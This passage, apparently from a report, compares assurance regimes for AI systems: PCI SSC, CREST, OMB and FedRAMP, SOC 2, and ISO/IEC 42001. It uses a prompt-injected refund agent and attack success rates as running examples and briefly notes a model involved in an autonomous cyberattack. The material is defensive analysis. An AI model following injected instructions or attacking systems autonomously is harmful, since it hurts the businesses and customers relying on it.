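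The council gives two reasons for keeping a person in charge. First, AI can make mistakes, such as misreading a requirement or writing a generic summary that leaves out an important fact. Second, "as a tool it cannot be held responsible", so the lead assessor and the assessor's company are responsible for the conclusion and bear the consequences of poor AI output. The first reason will weaken as models improve, and some of the council's limits on using AI for interpretation may look dated. The second doesn't depend on accuracy, because the council can hold an assessor responsible by withdrawing their qualification, which it can't do with a language model.

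Other bodies that oversee assessors have taken a similar position. In *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025), UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, expects the laboratories, inspectors and certifiers it accredits to assign responsibility for overseeing their AI systems, review how well the systems perform, and consider whether AI could affect their own competence, consistency or impartiality.

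### The council's 2026 advice on AI systems

In 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council published *Security Considerations for AI Systems*, which covers the AI that companies use in payment environments. *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the council recommends adversarially testing an AI system's safeguards before extensively testing its ordinary functions, then monitoring and revalidating the system for as long as it is in use. The council also wants a suitable person to formally accept responsibility for the system's output.

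The council warns against letting the same AI system access sensitive data, communicate externally and take unrestricted input from untrusted sources. If a business process needs all three, the company should divide the work among agents with different permissions. A refund agent could easily do all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends replies. The council also calls for humans to explicitly approve actions involving readable card data.

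This advice comes closer to requiring adversarial tests of AI than anything in PCI DSS does. But existing PCI requirements take precedence over it, and a company that skips the tests doesn't breach the standard for that reason alone.

### When an AI agent runs the penetration test

Requirement 11.4 doesn't mention AI agents. It calls for a qualified person or firm, so a tester who plans an agent's attack, supervises it and verifies the findings has a good case for meeting the requirement. A company that buys access to an attack platform and forwards the report has a much weaker case, even if the platform is excellent. Some vendors advertise that assessors accept their automated tests, but those assurances don't bind an assessor.

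CREST, an international non-profit body that accredits security-testing companies, reported in March 2026 that 69 per cent of penetration-testing providers already used AI. It found that 47 per cent used it for reporting and 44 per cent for scanning and related tasks, but only 9 per cent used autonomous agents to carry out tests.

CREST's principles for AI, last updated in May, allow "autonomous or semi-autonomous activities" as long as competent people oversee them by reviewing the output, challenging the AI's decisions and intervening where necessary. Under the principles, providers also tell clients about relevant uses of AI and keep records that someone else can review.

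CREST turned these commitments into an accreditation on 28 July. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, described two sets of requirements, one for how a company governs its use of AI and one for how it uses AI in penetration tests. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) explained that the new module is optional but falls under CREST's existing complaints and disciplinary process. Clients can therefore complain to CREST about an accredited firm's use of AI.

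Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten companies to earn the accreditation. It covers how they work, not the result of any particular test, so it doesn't show a buyer whether an AI agent missed something. It may still save the buyer some work. For example, Atlassian wrote in *RFC-124* that it would let companies selling apps on its marketplace choose testers from a CREST list, which reduces the need to approve each firm individually.

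Providers are more cautious about using AI where the stakes are higher. In threat-led penetration testing, testers imitate the attackers that a bank or other organisation is likely to face. CREST surveyed 26 providers of such tests and found that 81 per cent used AI beyond experimentation (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*). But none of the 11 regulated providers that answered questions about autonomy let AI carry out testing activities on its own, although one commercial provider did.

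The sample is small and shows what providers permit rather than what agents can do. Providers' main worries included keeping control of the test and protecting client data, and 62 per cent thought autonomous testing clearly required the client's explicit approval. Even a skilled agent could interrupt real payments if it strayed outside the agreed scope of a bank test.

If an agent has to wait for human approval before each step, the simulated attack may be slower than a real one, and the bank's defenders may seem better at catching intruders than they are. CREST recommends documenting such changes to the test conditions and considering how they affect the conclusions.

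### How far the comparison carries

PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful once someone turns broad objectives into defined requirements, common tests and evidence. PCI DSS does this for card data, and several of its rules would transfer easily to AI. A company could test its agent every year and after significant changes, use testers who don't report to the agent's managers, and test again after each fix.

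Retesting a fix is harder with a language model, though. When a server has a known flaw, the company installs the patch and the tester repeats the attack, which normally either works or doesn't. With an AI refund agent, the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next thirty.

Suppose an attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time. The vendor rewrites the agent's instructions, and a tester then repeats the attack 20 times without success. Even if the rewrite changed nothing, all 20 attempts would fail 54 per cent of the time (0.97^20), assuming the attempts are independent. The tester would need 99 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success if the attack still worked at the old rate.

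Failing the agent for any successful attempt would create the opposite problem. If the rewrite had cut the success rate from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, 99 attempts would still produce at least one success about 63 per cent of the time, so the agent would probably fail the retest despite a real improvement. A server can often pass once its flaw is fixed, but a workable rule for AI therefore needs a maximum acceptable success rate and a number of attempts, both set in advance.

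There may also be no patch. New instructions or further training can make an attack less likely to work without eliminating it, and can introduce weaknesses elsewhere. PCI DSS offers a partial precedent. A company that can't meet a requirement for a legitimate technical reason may use compensating controls, which are other safeguards that reduce the same risk. For an AI agent that issues refunds, one such control would be a rule that refunds go only to the original card.

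"Significant change" is also harder to define. A shop generally knows when it replaces a server, but the supplier of its agent's model may update that model without the shop touching anything. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* acknowledges that rapid change makes the risks of AI systems difficult to understand. The council now recommends continuous monitoring, which suits such systems better than an annual test.

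Testers may need different skills too. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* points out that conventional penetration testers may never have dealt with prompt injection or attacks that manipulate the documents a model retrieves. CREST introduced a separate accreditation in August 2026 for companies that test AI systems, so a firm with a strong record of testing payment networks isn't necessarily qualified to test a chatbot.

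The sample report wouldn't count as the quarterly external scan. It also wouldn't qualify as a penetration test, even if the refund agent handled card data, because it covers only the agent and nobody qualified has verified the findings. The vendor's security staff could do the testing if they had the right skills and were separate from the agent's managers. An assessor could start from their logs but would have to reach a conclusion without relying on the model judge.

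## US government purchasing: independent review and machine-produced evidence

The US government publishes its terms for buying AI, so outsiders can see what one very large customer accepts as proof. A federal agency that wants to use a company's AI service must decide whether the risk of using AI for that purpose is acceptable and whether the computer system behind the service is secure enough. Each decision needs its own approval from an official.

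The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued two memos in April 2025 that govern the first decision. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, known as M-25-22, covers how they buy it. For the second decision, agencies can draw on FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, which now prefers evidence that software produces continuously over documents that people write once a year.

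### Testing and review of high-impact uses

The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects on, for example, people's rights, health and safety, or access to housing, credit or government services. A tool that decides who qualifies for public housing would normally count, while one that drafts replies to press enquiries would not. A use can still be high-impact even if a person approves each decision.

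Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. Agencies often can't see a vendor's code or model, so OMB lets them query the service and observe its answers, or give test data to the vendor and get the results back. An agency learns less by handing over its test data, because the vendor sees the data and runs the test itself.

The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on the public. A reviewer within the agency "who has not been involved in the development" checks the assessment for gaps. That wording suits AI an agency builds itself. When an agency buys a finished product, none of its staff developed it, so on a literal reading the official who chose the vendor could be the independent reviewer. The agency must pass the reviewer's comments to whoever accepts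 the risk, but the reviewer doesn't have to test the system and can't block it.

The official who accepts the risk signs the assessment, so the decision can be traced to one person. OMB wants agencies to give this job to trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably people who are accountable for what the AI is supposed to achieve. Such an official knows the work but may also be the person who most wants the tool.

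Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses followed these rules, and must stop any use that doesn't. There are two main ways around the rules:

- **Waivers.** An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must reconfirm the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary.
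- **Pilots.** A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency must still follow the rules where practicable.

The memo replaced a Biden-era memo that had similar elements. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy organisation, considers the new version more flexible but harder to implement consistently, because each agency has to build more of its own system for governing AI.

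Neither memo requires adversarial testing. M-25-21 lists deliberate manipulation of an AI system as a source of risk, and M-25-22 mentions red-teaming only in a footnote about work the memo doesn't cover. An agency could therefore test the housing tool on a thousand honest applications without ever trying an application that has instructions hidden in an attached payslip.

### What the contract must allow

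M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts they have extended since then. It exempts common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

Agencies must, as far as practicable, test the systems on offer before choosing one. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. In ISO/IEC's terms, these are second-party tests because the agency is the buyer.

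When the agency runs its own evaluations, it must use test data that it has defined. The data should resemble what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should have no access to it. This prevents the vendor from training its product on the test questions, which would raise the score without improving the product. However, withholding the data conflicts with M-25-21's suggestion of giving evaluation data to the vendor. An agency that shares its data should probably write new questions for its next test.

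Vendors must give the agency the access and time it needs for testing. The agency can let the vendor do the testing, but must then monitor the work closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". For an attack test, those results would include the prompts, responses and judge's verdicts as well as the success rate. The contract must also describe the vendor's testing procedures and can't prohibit the agency from sharing the results internally.

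OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and to return to the old version if the new one falls short. A contract clause like this would let the buyer set the pass mark, whereas NIST's framework leaves that to the organisation using it.

### Independence in NIST's security controls

The decision about security draws on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Federal agencies must use this catalogue, while the AI framework is voluntary. Control CA-2(1) calls for independent assessors, and CA-8(1) calls for independent penetration testers.

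Under both controls, assessors are independent if they have no actual or perceived conflicts of interest over the system's development, operation or management. They can't judge their own work, but they can come from another part of the same organisation. This definition excludes both the people who built a system and those who run it, whereas NIST's MEASURE 1.3 and the payment-card rules each focus on only one of these groups.

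SP 800-53 also makes the authorising official responsible for deciding whether the assessors are independent enough. This senior official approves a system for use and accepts the risk of running it. For a low-risk website, a colleague from another office may be enough, while a system holding medical records may need an outside firm.

Another control, CA-8(2), covers red-team exercises that imitate an adversary's attempts to break into an organisation's systems. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) includes both independent penetration testing and red-team exercises in the yearly assessment of moderate-risk and high-risk services on the older approval route. The equivalent rule for the new route doesn't specifically name either.

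NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general, so a red team could satisfy them by breaking into the servers behind a chatbot without trying to trick the chatbot. In August 2025 NIST proposed AI overlays, which are selections of controls adapted to a particular kind of system. Its concept paper covered generative AI assistants, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers.

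### How FedRAMP 20x works

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews cloud services so that many agencies can reuse the results. Its older route, Rev5, requires providers to show that they meet many SP 800-53 controls. The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, announced a faster route called 20x in March 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the current rules took effect for new 20x certifications on 4 July 2026 and apply to existing ones from January 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027.

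A 20x certification proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The provider explains how it achieves each Key Security Indicator, a short statement of a security outcome. One example in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that automated tests check changes to the service throughout deployment. The provider chooses its own methods and measurements.
2. The provider gathers evidence that each measure exists and that it works. For a firewall, it first confirms that the blocking rules are in place and then that they are actually blocking traffic.
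3. Software repeats as many of these checks as possible and reports the results in a form that other programs can read. In the second pilot, automated checks had to cover at least 70 per cent of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business.
4. An independent assessor examines both the security measures and the process that produces the results. The current rules in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tell assessors to review the measures themselves, including code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots.
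5. The assessor summarises the findings, including failures and disputes. The provider adds them to its certification package and may change the formatting but not the meaning. The assessor then checks that the provider has done this properly.
6. FedRAMP decides whether to certify the service, and each agency decides whether to authorise it for its own use.

FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires providers to issue a report every three months after certification, even in the entry-level class. In higher classes, an independent assessor also reviews every indicator at least once a year.

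The provider and assessor can work in the same software and talk throughout the assessment. Assessors may suggest improvements unless this is likely to compromise their objectivity. FedRAMP warns them not to design a provider's solution and then certify their own work. The provider still hires and pays the assessor, except in very rare cases where FedRAMP does the assessment itself.

A service can still be authorised despite doubts from assessors who don't depend on the provider for their fees. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes the government's own review of a Microsoft service called GCC High. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected data moving between servers, and in late 2024 the reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the service anyway.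 This happened under the older process, but faster evidence wouldn't necessarily have changed the result, because the reviewers already knew about the gap.

*FedRAMP 20x Assessment*, a guide from the consultancy Elevate Consult, says that under 20x the provider alone is responsible for the accuracy and completeness of what it submits, while the assessor verifies the information but doesn't certify it. FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment*, however, expected assessors in the second pilot to "attest to the quality and compliance" of the provider's materials. Whatever the assessor concludes, an agency official must still authorise the system before the agency deploys it.

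### What the pilots showed

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and tested whether the method could work for low-risk services. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that staff reviewed only 13 of the 26 complete submissions during the pilot. The submissions ranged in quality from excellent to "terribly confusing". None of the participants wanted to reuse an existing assessment such as a SOC 2 report, although many software companies already have one.

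The second pilot extended the method to moderate-risk services between November 2025 and March 2026. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and issued the first approvals on 6 March (FedRAMP, 2026). Reviews went much faster when the provider had clearly defined what counted as a failed check and the assessor had read the code behind it. But assessors were unsure how deeply to test and how much of each service to cover.

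These results show that companies can produce such evidence and that the government can review it, though not that 20x is better at finding weaknesses. FedRAMP credits the new approach with improving security, but neither recap compares the weaknesses it found with those a traditional audit of the same service would have found.

Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gives the position in early November:

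| Class | Closest older level | Yearly independent assessment | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; a new entry level | Optional under FedRAMP's own rules | 7 |
| B | Low | Required | 12, all from the pilots |
| C | Moderate | Required | 1 under the full rules, plus about 14 from the pilots |
| D | High | Required | None |

Perplexity holds the only full Class C certification, and the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture can now use its AI search service. Google's Gemini for Government has a Class B pilot certification, and Anthropic and other companies have started the process. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets agencies build OpenAI's models into their own software.

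### A secure service can contain an untested model

These certifications cover the security of the service, including who can log in, how the provider separates customers' data and how it controls changes. They don't establish that the model gives correct answers or resists manipulation.

FedRAMP's criteria for prioritising AI services have the same focus, and none of those in effect in August 2025 concerned the model's behaviour. According to FedRAMP (2025), a chatbot needed protection for customer data and features such as single sign-on. It also needed either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's chief information officers. Finally, it had to be available through a government purchasing schedule and able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

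The model can also change while the service keeps its certification. When OpenAI announced its approval in April, agencies could use GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by August agencies could use the newer GPT-5.6 models through the same authorised service. One of the new models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier.

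Reusing the approval is reasonable for the login system and data storage, which may not have changed, but reusing an agency's earlier tests of the model is much less reasonable. Under M-25-21, an agency's impact assessment must provide for a reassessment after a significant modification, meaning a change to the AI or its use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A new model could easily qualify, but the agency has to notice the change and run the tests. M-25-22 suggests that agencies consider requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features or components.

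### What automated evidence can prove

Automated evidence is most useful for facts that change quickly and are easy to check. A screenshot of a security setting shows its value at one moment, perhaps eleven months before the next audit. A program can check the setting every hour and record when it changes.

A program can also check every item instead of a sample. Suppose ten of a provider's 1,000 servers have the wrong setting. An assessor who inspects a random sample of 25 has about a 78 per cent chance of missing all ten, while a program that checks all 1,000 will find them. Another assessor can run the same program and should get the same answer. FedRAMP notes that many modern cloud services with good automation don't need to rely on samples.

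The usual objection is that a program checks only what its author encoded. If the list of 1,000 servers leaves out 50 in another data centre, the check will pass every hour without examining those 50, because every run uses the same incomplete list.

FedRAMP largely accepts this and tells assessors that "Automation is not proof by itself." It warns that a green status on a dashboard can hide missing accounts, an incomplete inventory or a manual step that never happened. Assessors should therefore trace important results by asking where the data came from, how the provider transformed it, which code or human decision produced the result and what would have counted as failure. In the example, an assessor who compared the server list with the provider's electricity or hosting bills might find the other 50.

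Assessors must also distinguish a bad result from a faulty check. If a check correctly reports 12 unprotected accounts, the provider needs to fix those accounts. A check that reports none because it can't connect to the accounts database is more worrying, although its result looks better on the dashboard.

This addresses faulty code and missing data well, provided that assessors have the skill and time to look for them. Uncertainty in the second pilot about depth and coverage suggests that this was not yet settled in practice. The approach is weaker against risks the provider never chose to measure. For example, a provider could satisfy the indicator on automated testing of changes with a program that confirms a chatbot starts correctly after each update. The provider could add 500 attack prompts to that program, but the indicator's wording doesn't require this.

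Attack tests are also hard to reconcile with FedRAMP's advice that a check should produce "the same result from the same facts", because a language model's answers can vary between runs. An assessor could still compare the failure rate with a range agreed beforehand. If a model scored the answers, the assessor would have to test that model too, because FedRAMP says evidence from opaque tools deserves scrutiny.

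An agency buying the refund agent couldn't treat the sample report as its own independent evaluation, because the vendor chose the prompts and ran the test unsupervised. Complete logs would help the agency check the results, though. A FedRAMP assessor would probably have no reason to ask for the report, and would need to examine the attack tool and the model judge before accepting it as evidence for a security indicator. If the agency's use of the agent were high-impact, an agency official would have to sign to accept the risk, even if the vendor had signed the report.

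## SOC 2 reports: what an accountant's signed opinion covers

Few private customers can negotiate the testing rights that a federal agency can. American businesses that buy software often ask the vendor for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report instead. In it, an accounting firm gives a signed opinion on the controls that protect customers' data, such as rules on who may log in. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for these reports.

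There is no SOC 2 certification, although vendors often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 report is the result of an examination, and that a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) must sign it. The report provides the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. In ISO/IEC's terms, the accountant's opinion is a third-party attestation.

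### How the examination works

1. The vendor chooses the system to examine and one or more of five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.
2. The vendor's management describes the system and its controls. One control might be that nobody can release a new version of the refund agent until a second engineer has approved it.
3. Management signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls meet the AICPA's criteria. This is a first-party statement.
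4. The accountant designs and carries out tests. For the approval rule, the accountant might pick 25 releases from the year's list and look for a record of approval for each.
5. The accountant signs an opinion on the description and the controls. If the problems are serious enough, the opinion is qualified or adverse.

A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often three to twelve months, and also addresses whether the controls worked throughout it. A vendor that introduced its approval rule on Monday could obtain a Type 1 opinion dated Tuesday, before anyone had followed the rule.

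A Type 2 report also lists the accountant's tests and their results, which are worth reading even when the opinion is favourable. If two of the 25 releases had no approval, the accountant would report both exceptions but might still conclude that the controls as a whole were effective. Buyers have to ask for the full report to see these results, because its use is restricted to readers who know enough about the system to understand it.

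### What the opinion leaves out

The vendor might list another control under which its security staff run an attack tool before each release and the head of security reviews the results. The accountant would check that each sampled release had a test report and a review. The control could pass even if the attack success rate rose from 3 per cent before one release to 30 per cent before the next.

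If the vendor's rule instead blocked any release with a failure rate above 5 per cent, the accountant would look for releases that broke it. An accountant can object that a control is too weak to meet the criteria, but the criteria don't set a maximum failure rate for AI agents, so the vendor largely decides whether to set one.

The accountant also judges the controls partly by whether they are good enough for the vendor to keep its promises to customers. A contract stating that the agent never refunds more than $200 without human approval gives the accountant something definite to examine, unlike a promise of "industry-leading AI safety."

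Processing integrity is the category closest to the agent's behaviour, because it covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. A refund to a fraudster would arguably fail on at least two of these. But the vendor can leave this category out and obtain an opinion on security alone.

The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) mentions penetration testing as one way for management to evaluate its controls. The mention is in a "point of focus", which is a suggestion about what to consider, not a requirement. A vendor can therefore receive a favourable SOC 2 opinion even if nobody has tested its product by attacking it. The accountant examines the vendor's controls and doesn't normally try to break the system.

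### The accountant's independence

The vendor chooses and pays the accountant, as it does with most of the assessors described so far. The AICPA's Code of Professional Conduct requires the accountant to be independent of the vendor. The audit firm Sensiba's *AICPA Emphasizes Auditor Independence in the SOC 2 Industry* discusses the risk that an accountant who helps a client set up its controls will later judge that same work.

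SOC 2 audits often involve a software company, known as a tool provider, that sells the client programs for collecting evidence and tracking controls. Many tool providers also refer their customers to accounting firms, so a firm may depend on a tool provider for future clients even if it has no ties to the clients themselves.

The AICPA's magazine lists arrangements that can threaten an accountant's independence or objectivity in the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*:

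- The accountant gets a large share of new clients from one tool provider.
- The provider sells the examination as part of a package and sets the accountant's fee.
- The provider imposes a deadline without regard to how much work the accountant thinks is necessary.
- The provider has a contractual right to observe the audit work or sit in on discussions with the client.

None of these automatically disqualifies the accountant, although independence may be impaired if a provider effectively controls the fee. The accountant must judge how serious the threat is, apply safeguards, and decline the work if the safeguards aren't enough. If the provider is responsible for part of what the accountant is examining, the accountant must also be independent of the provider.

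### What the signature exposes the firm to

An accounting firm that signs a SOC 2 opinion is accountable for the quality of its examination. In peer review, accountants from another firm periodically inspect a sample of its work. The AICPA can discipline its members, and state boards of accountancy can suspend or revoke licences. Clients may also sue for negligence, and so may some other people who relied on the report, depending on state law.

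The firm may also be liable for what others say on its behalf. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, points out in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that this can happen if the firm endorses a third party's false claim by action or silence. A tool provider that advertises a "100% pass rate" could therefore create a problem for the accountants it works with.

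The accountant's signed opinion doesn't insure the buyer against a security breach. If thieves stole customer data a month after a favourable opinion, the theft alone wouldn't show that the accountant had done anything wrong. A claimant would normally have to show that the examination fell short of professional standards.

### When a tool's output counts as evidence

Accountants may use the records a compliance tool collects. The audit firm Linford & Co notes that they can often take these records directly from the tool, which can save a client from submitting dozens of screenshots. But the accountant can't simply accept the tool's verdict that a control "passed". Moss Adams' *Key Considerations for Service Organizations When Purchasing SOC 2 Tools* (2021) stresses that the accountant's responsibilities are the same with or without a tool.

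SOC 2 examinations fall under attestation standards that require accountants to check that information from the client is accurate and complete enough for their purpose. A separate standard, the AICPA's SAS No. 142, sets similar requirements for evidence in audits of financial statements for periods ending on or after 15 December 2022. Auditors must consider whether information is relevant and reliable, including where it came from. Reliability depends on accuracy, completeness, authenticity and freedom from bias.

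Suppose a tool reports that 12 employees left the vendor during the year and that the vendor cancelled each one's accounts within a day. The accountant could compare the 12 names with the payroll, check the login records for a few of them, and read the rule the tool uses to classify an account as cancelled. If the payroll showed 15 departures, the tool's perfect score would be much weaker evidence that the vendor cancels accounts on time, because the tool missed three of them.

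The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US, adopted more specific rules on technology-assisted analysis in 2024. They apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies' 2026 accounts will be the first covered. They don't govern SOC 2 examinations, but two of them would suit attack testing well.

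One rule applies when a client gives the auditor electronic information that it obtained from an outside source. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the client handled it, then test the information or the controls over it. For an attack test, this would mean checking that the vendor hadn't deleted embarrassing results from the tool's logs. The other rule applies when auditors use software to pick out unusual items. They must investigate what those items mean, and would need to do the same for an attack tool's list of flagged responses.

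AI makes reliability harder to judge. In October 2026 the AICPA published advice for financial auditors that distinguishes AI from standard automation, because the difference may affect how they assess risk (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). An auditor can predict an ordinary program's result by reading its rules, but a model judge has no such rules, so the auditor would need to know how often it is wrong.

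### The allegations against Delve

In 2026, a dispute over the company Delve raised the question of what happens if accountants sign reports without doing the work. Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that it says uses AI to prepare companies for SOC 2 and similar examinations in days instead of months. It raised $32 million in July 2025.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients accused Delve of faking compliance (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer alleged that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The writer also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, and that the audit firms then signed the reports without independent checks.

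The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them contained the same sentence about security software on staff computers. Some drafts included the auditor's conclusion before the client had supplied a description of its business.

Shared wording is weak evidence on its own, since companies with similar systems may start from the same template. The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type 2 reports in the leak stated that the auditor couldn't test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customer had left during the period. Even if each company had a 99 per cent chance of keeping every customer, the chance of all 259 doing so would be only about 7 per cent, assuming the outcomes were independent.

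Those sentences could have been placeholders for the auditor to replace. In response, DeepDelver compares several drafts with the final reports and finds that the text differs only in the auditor's signature. But that comparison covers far fewer reports than the leak, and it can't show what an auditor did before signing. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence, because they should record which items the auditor tested, when, and with what result.

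DeepDelver also said that Delve generated a web page advertising the security of the writer's company, and that the page listed a penetration test when the company had run only a vulnerability scan. If this is accurate, the page would have misled any customer who relied on it.

### Delve's answer and the auditors' part

Delve denied the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company said that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported that on 3 April Delve's founders called the allegations a "coordinated smear campaign" based partly on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. By then the start-up investor Y Combinator had parted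 ways with the company.

Delve later said it was dropping audit firms from its network if they didn't meet its standards, and offering all active customers free re-audits and penetration tests, according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. These steps are consistent with either side's account, as a company might take them because its reports were unsound or because its customers were worried.

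DeepDelver alleged that two audit firms had handled more than 99 per cent of Delve's clients over six months. One of them, Accorp, publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog Development Corporate.

As Delve says, the auditor is responsible for a SOC 2 opinion, even if someone else drafted every word of the report. But the drafting can still do harm, because an auditor who receives a finished conclusion with the client's evidence has less reason to look for problems. The AICPA's concerns about tool providers that control the fee, the deadline or the flow of clients apply here whether or not anyone committed fraud.

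### What the AICPA did

The AICPA posted a notice saying it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it did not name. It promised action against any members who had failed to follow professional standards, had not enrolled in peer review or had no licence, and said it would refer cases to state boards of accountancy where appropriate. The notice contains no finding against Delve or any auditor. The AICPA can discipline only its members, so it couldn't discipline a software company.

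The AICPA also changed its instructions to peer reviewers, who had often looked at a single SOC 2 examination per firm and so could miss a report copied from another. Under the May 2026 guidance, described in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs such as implausibly short timelines may select about five examinations from different partners and compare them.

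If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients because the firm didn't tailor them, the reviewer should treat the examinations as failing professional standards. The firm may then have to revise its quality controls or have outsiders review its completed work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews early to help them choose which examinations to inspect.

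This is a sensible response to the pattern that DeepDelver described, but it covers only firms enrolled in peer review and happens after customers have received the reports. Buyers can make a rougher check themselves by asking for the firm's latest peer review results and looking for controls specific to the product. For example, a report on a refund agent should mention refunds.

The AICPA has an interest in this dispute, since its members compete with firms that produce cheap reports in large numbers. Pawlicki also says most SOC 2 examinations are done properly, but the *Journal of Accountancy* gives no figures on how many are not.

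### Proposed criteria for AI

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria with points of focus on AI. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), these points cover prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring, AI governance, training data management, disclosure of AI-generated output and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If approved, the criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though accountants could adopt them earlier.

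Accountants would then have a clear reason to ask how a vendor protects its refund agent from hostile instructions. The vendor could answer with an attack test, but it might also point to a filter and a limit on refunds. As long as points of focus remain suggestions, the new text would not require attack testing or set an acceptable failure rate.

*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a separate proposal in November on the criteria for describing the vendor's system. This description sets the boundaries of the examination. If a vendor describes its order database but leaves out the agent that reads it, a buyer can't take the opinion as covering the agent.

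The AICPA is also working on a more direct review of AI products. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that in October the AICPA announced a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the company behind AIUC-1.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Some AI vendors offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, alongside a SOC 2 report or instead of one. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures that govern how it develops or uses AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, consider their effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

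| | SOC 2 Type 1 | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over a described system | Controls over a described system | The organisation's management of AI |
| Time covered | One date | A past period | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
| Who issues it | A licensed accounting firm | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body |
| What the buyer can read | The opinion and a description of the controls | The same, plus the tests and results | A certificate stating its scope |

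The certificate is more specific to AI than a SOC 2 report, but the buyer usually learns less from it about the evidence. An auditor would check whether the vendor has a procedure for testing its agent and follows it. The standard doesn't require an outsider to attack the agent, and it sets no pass mark for the result. A vendor could hold a valid certificate while its agent failed 3 per cent of attack tests, if it had assessed and dealt with that risk according to its own procedures.

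Certification bodies issue these certificates, not ISO. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these bodies, including their auditors' knowledge of AI. It adds to a general standard that requires certifiers to be impartial and bars them from selling management-system consultancy. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS can use both standards to decide whether a certifier is competent. Certifiers can also operate without accreditation, so a buyer should check who accredited the certifier as well as who issued the certificate.

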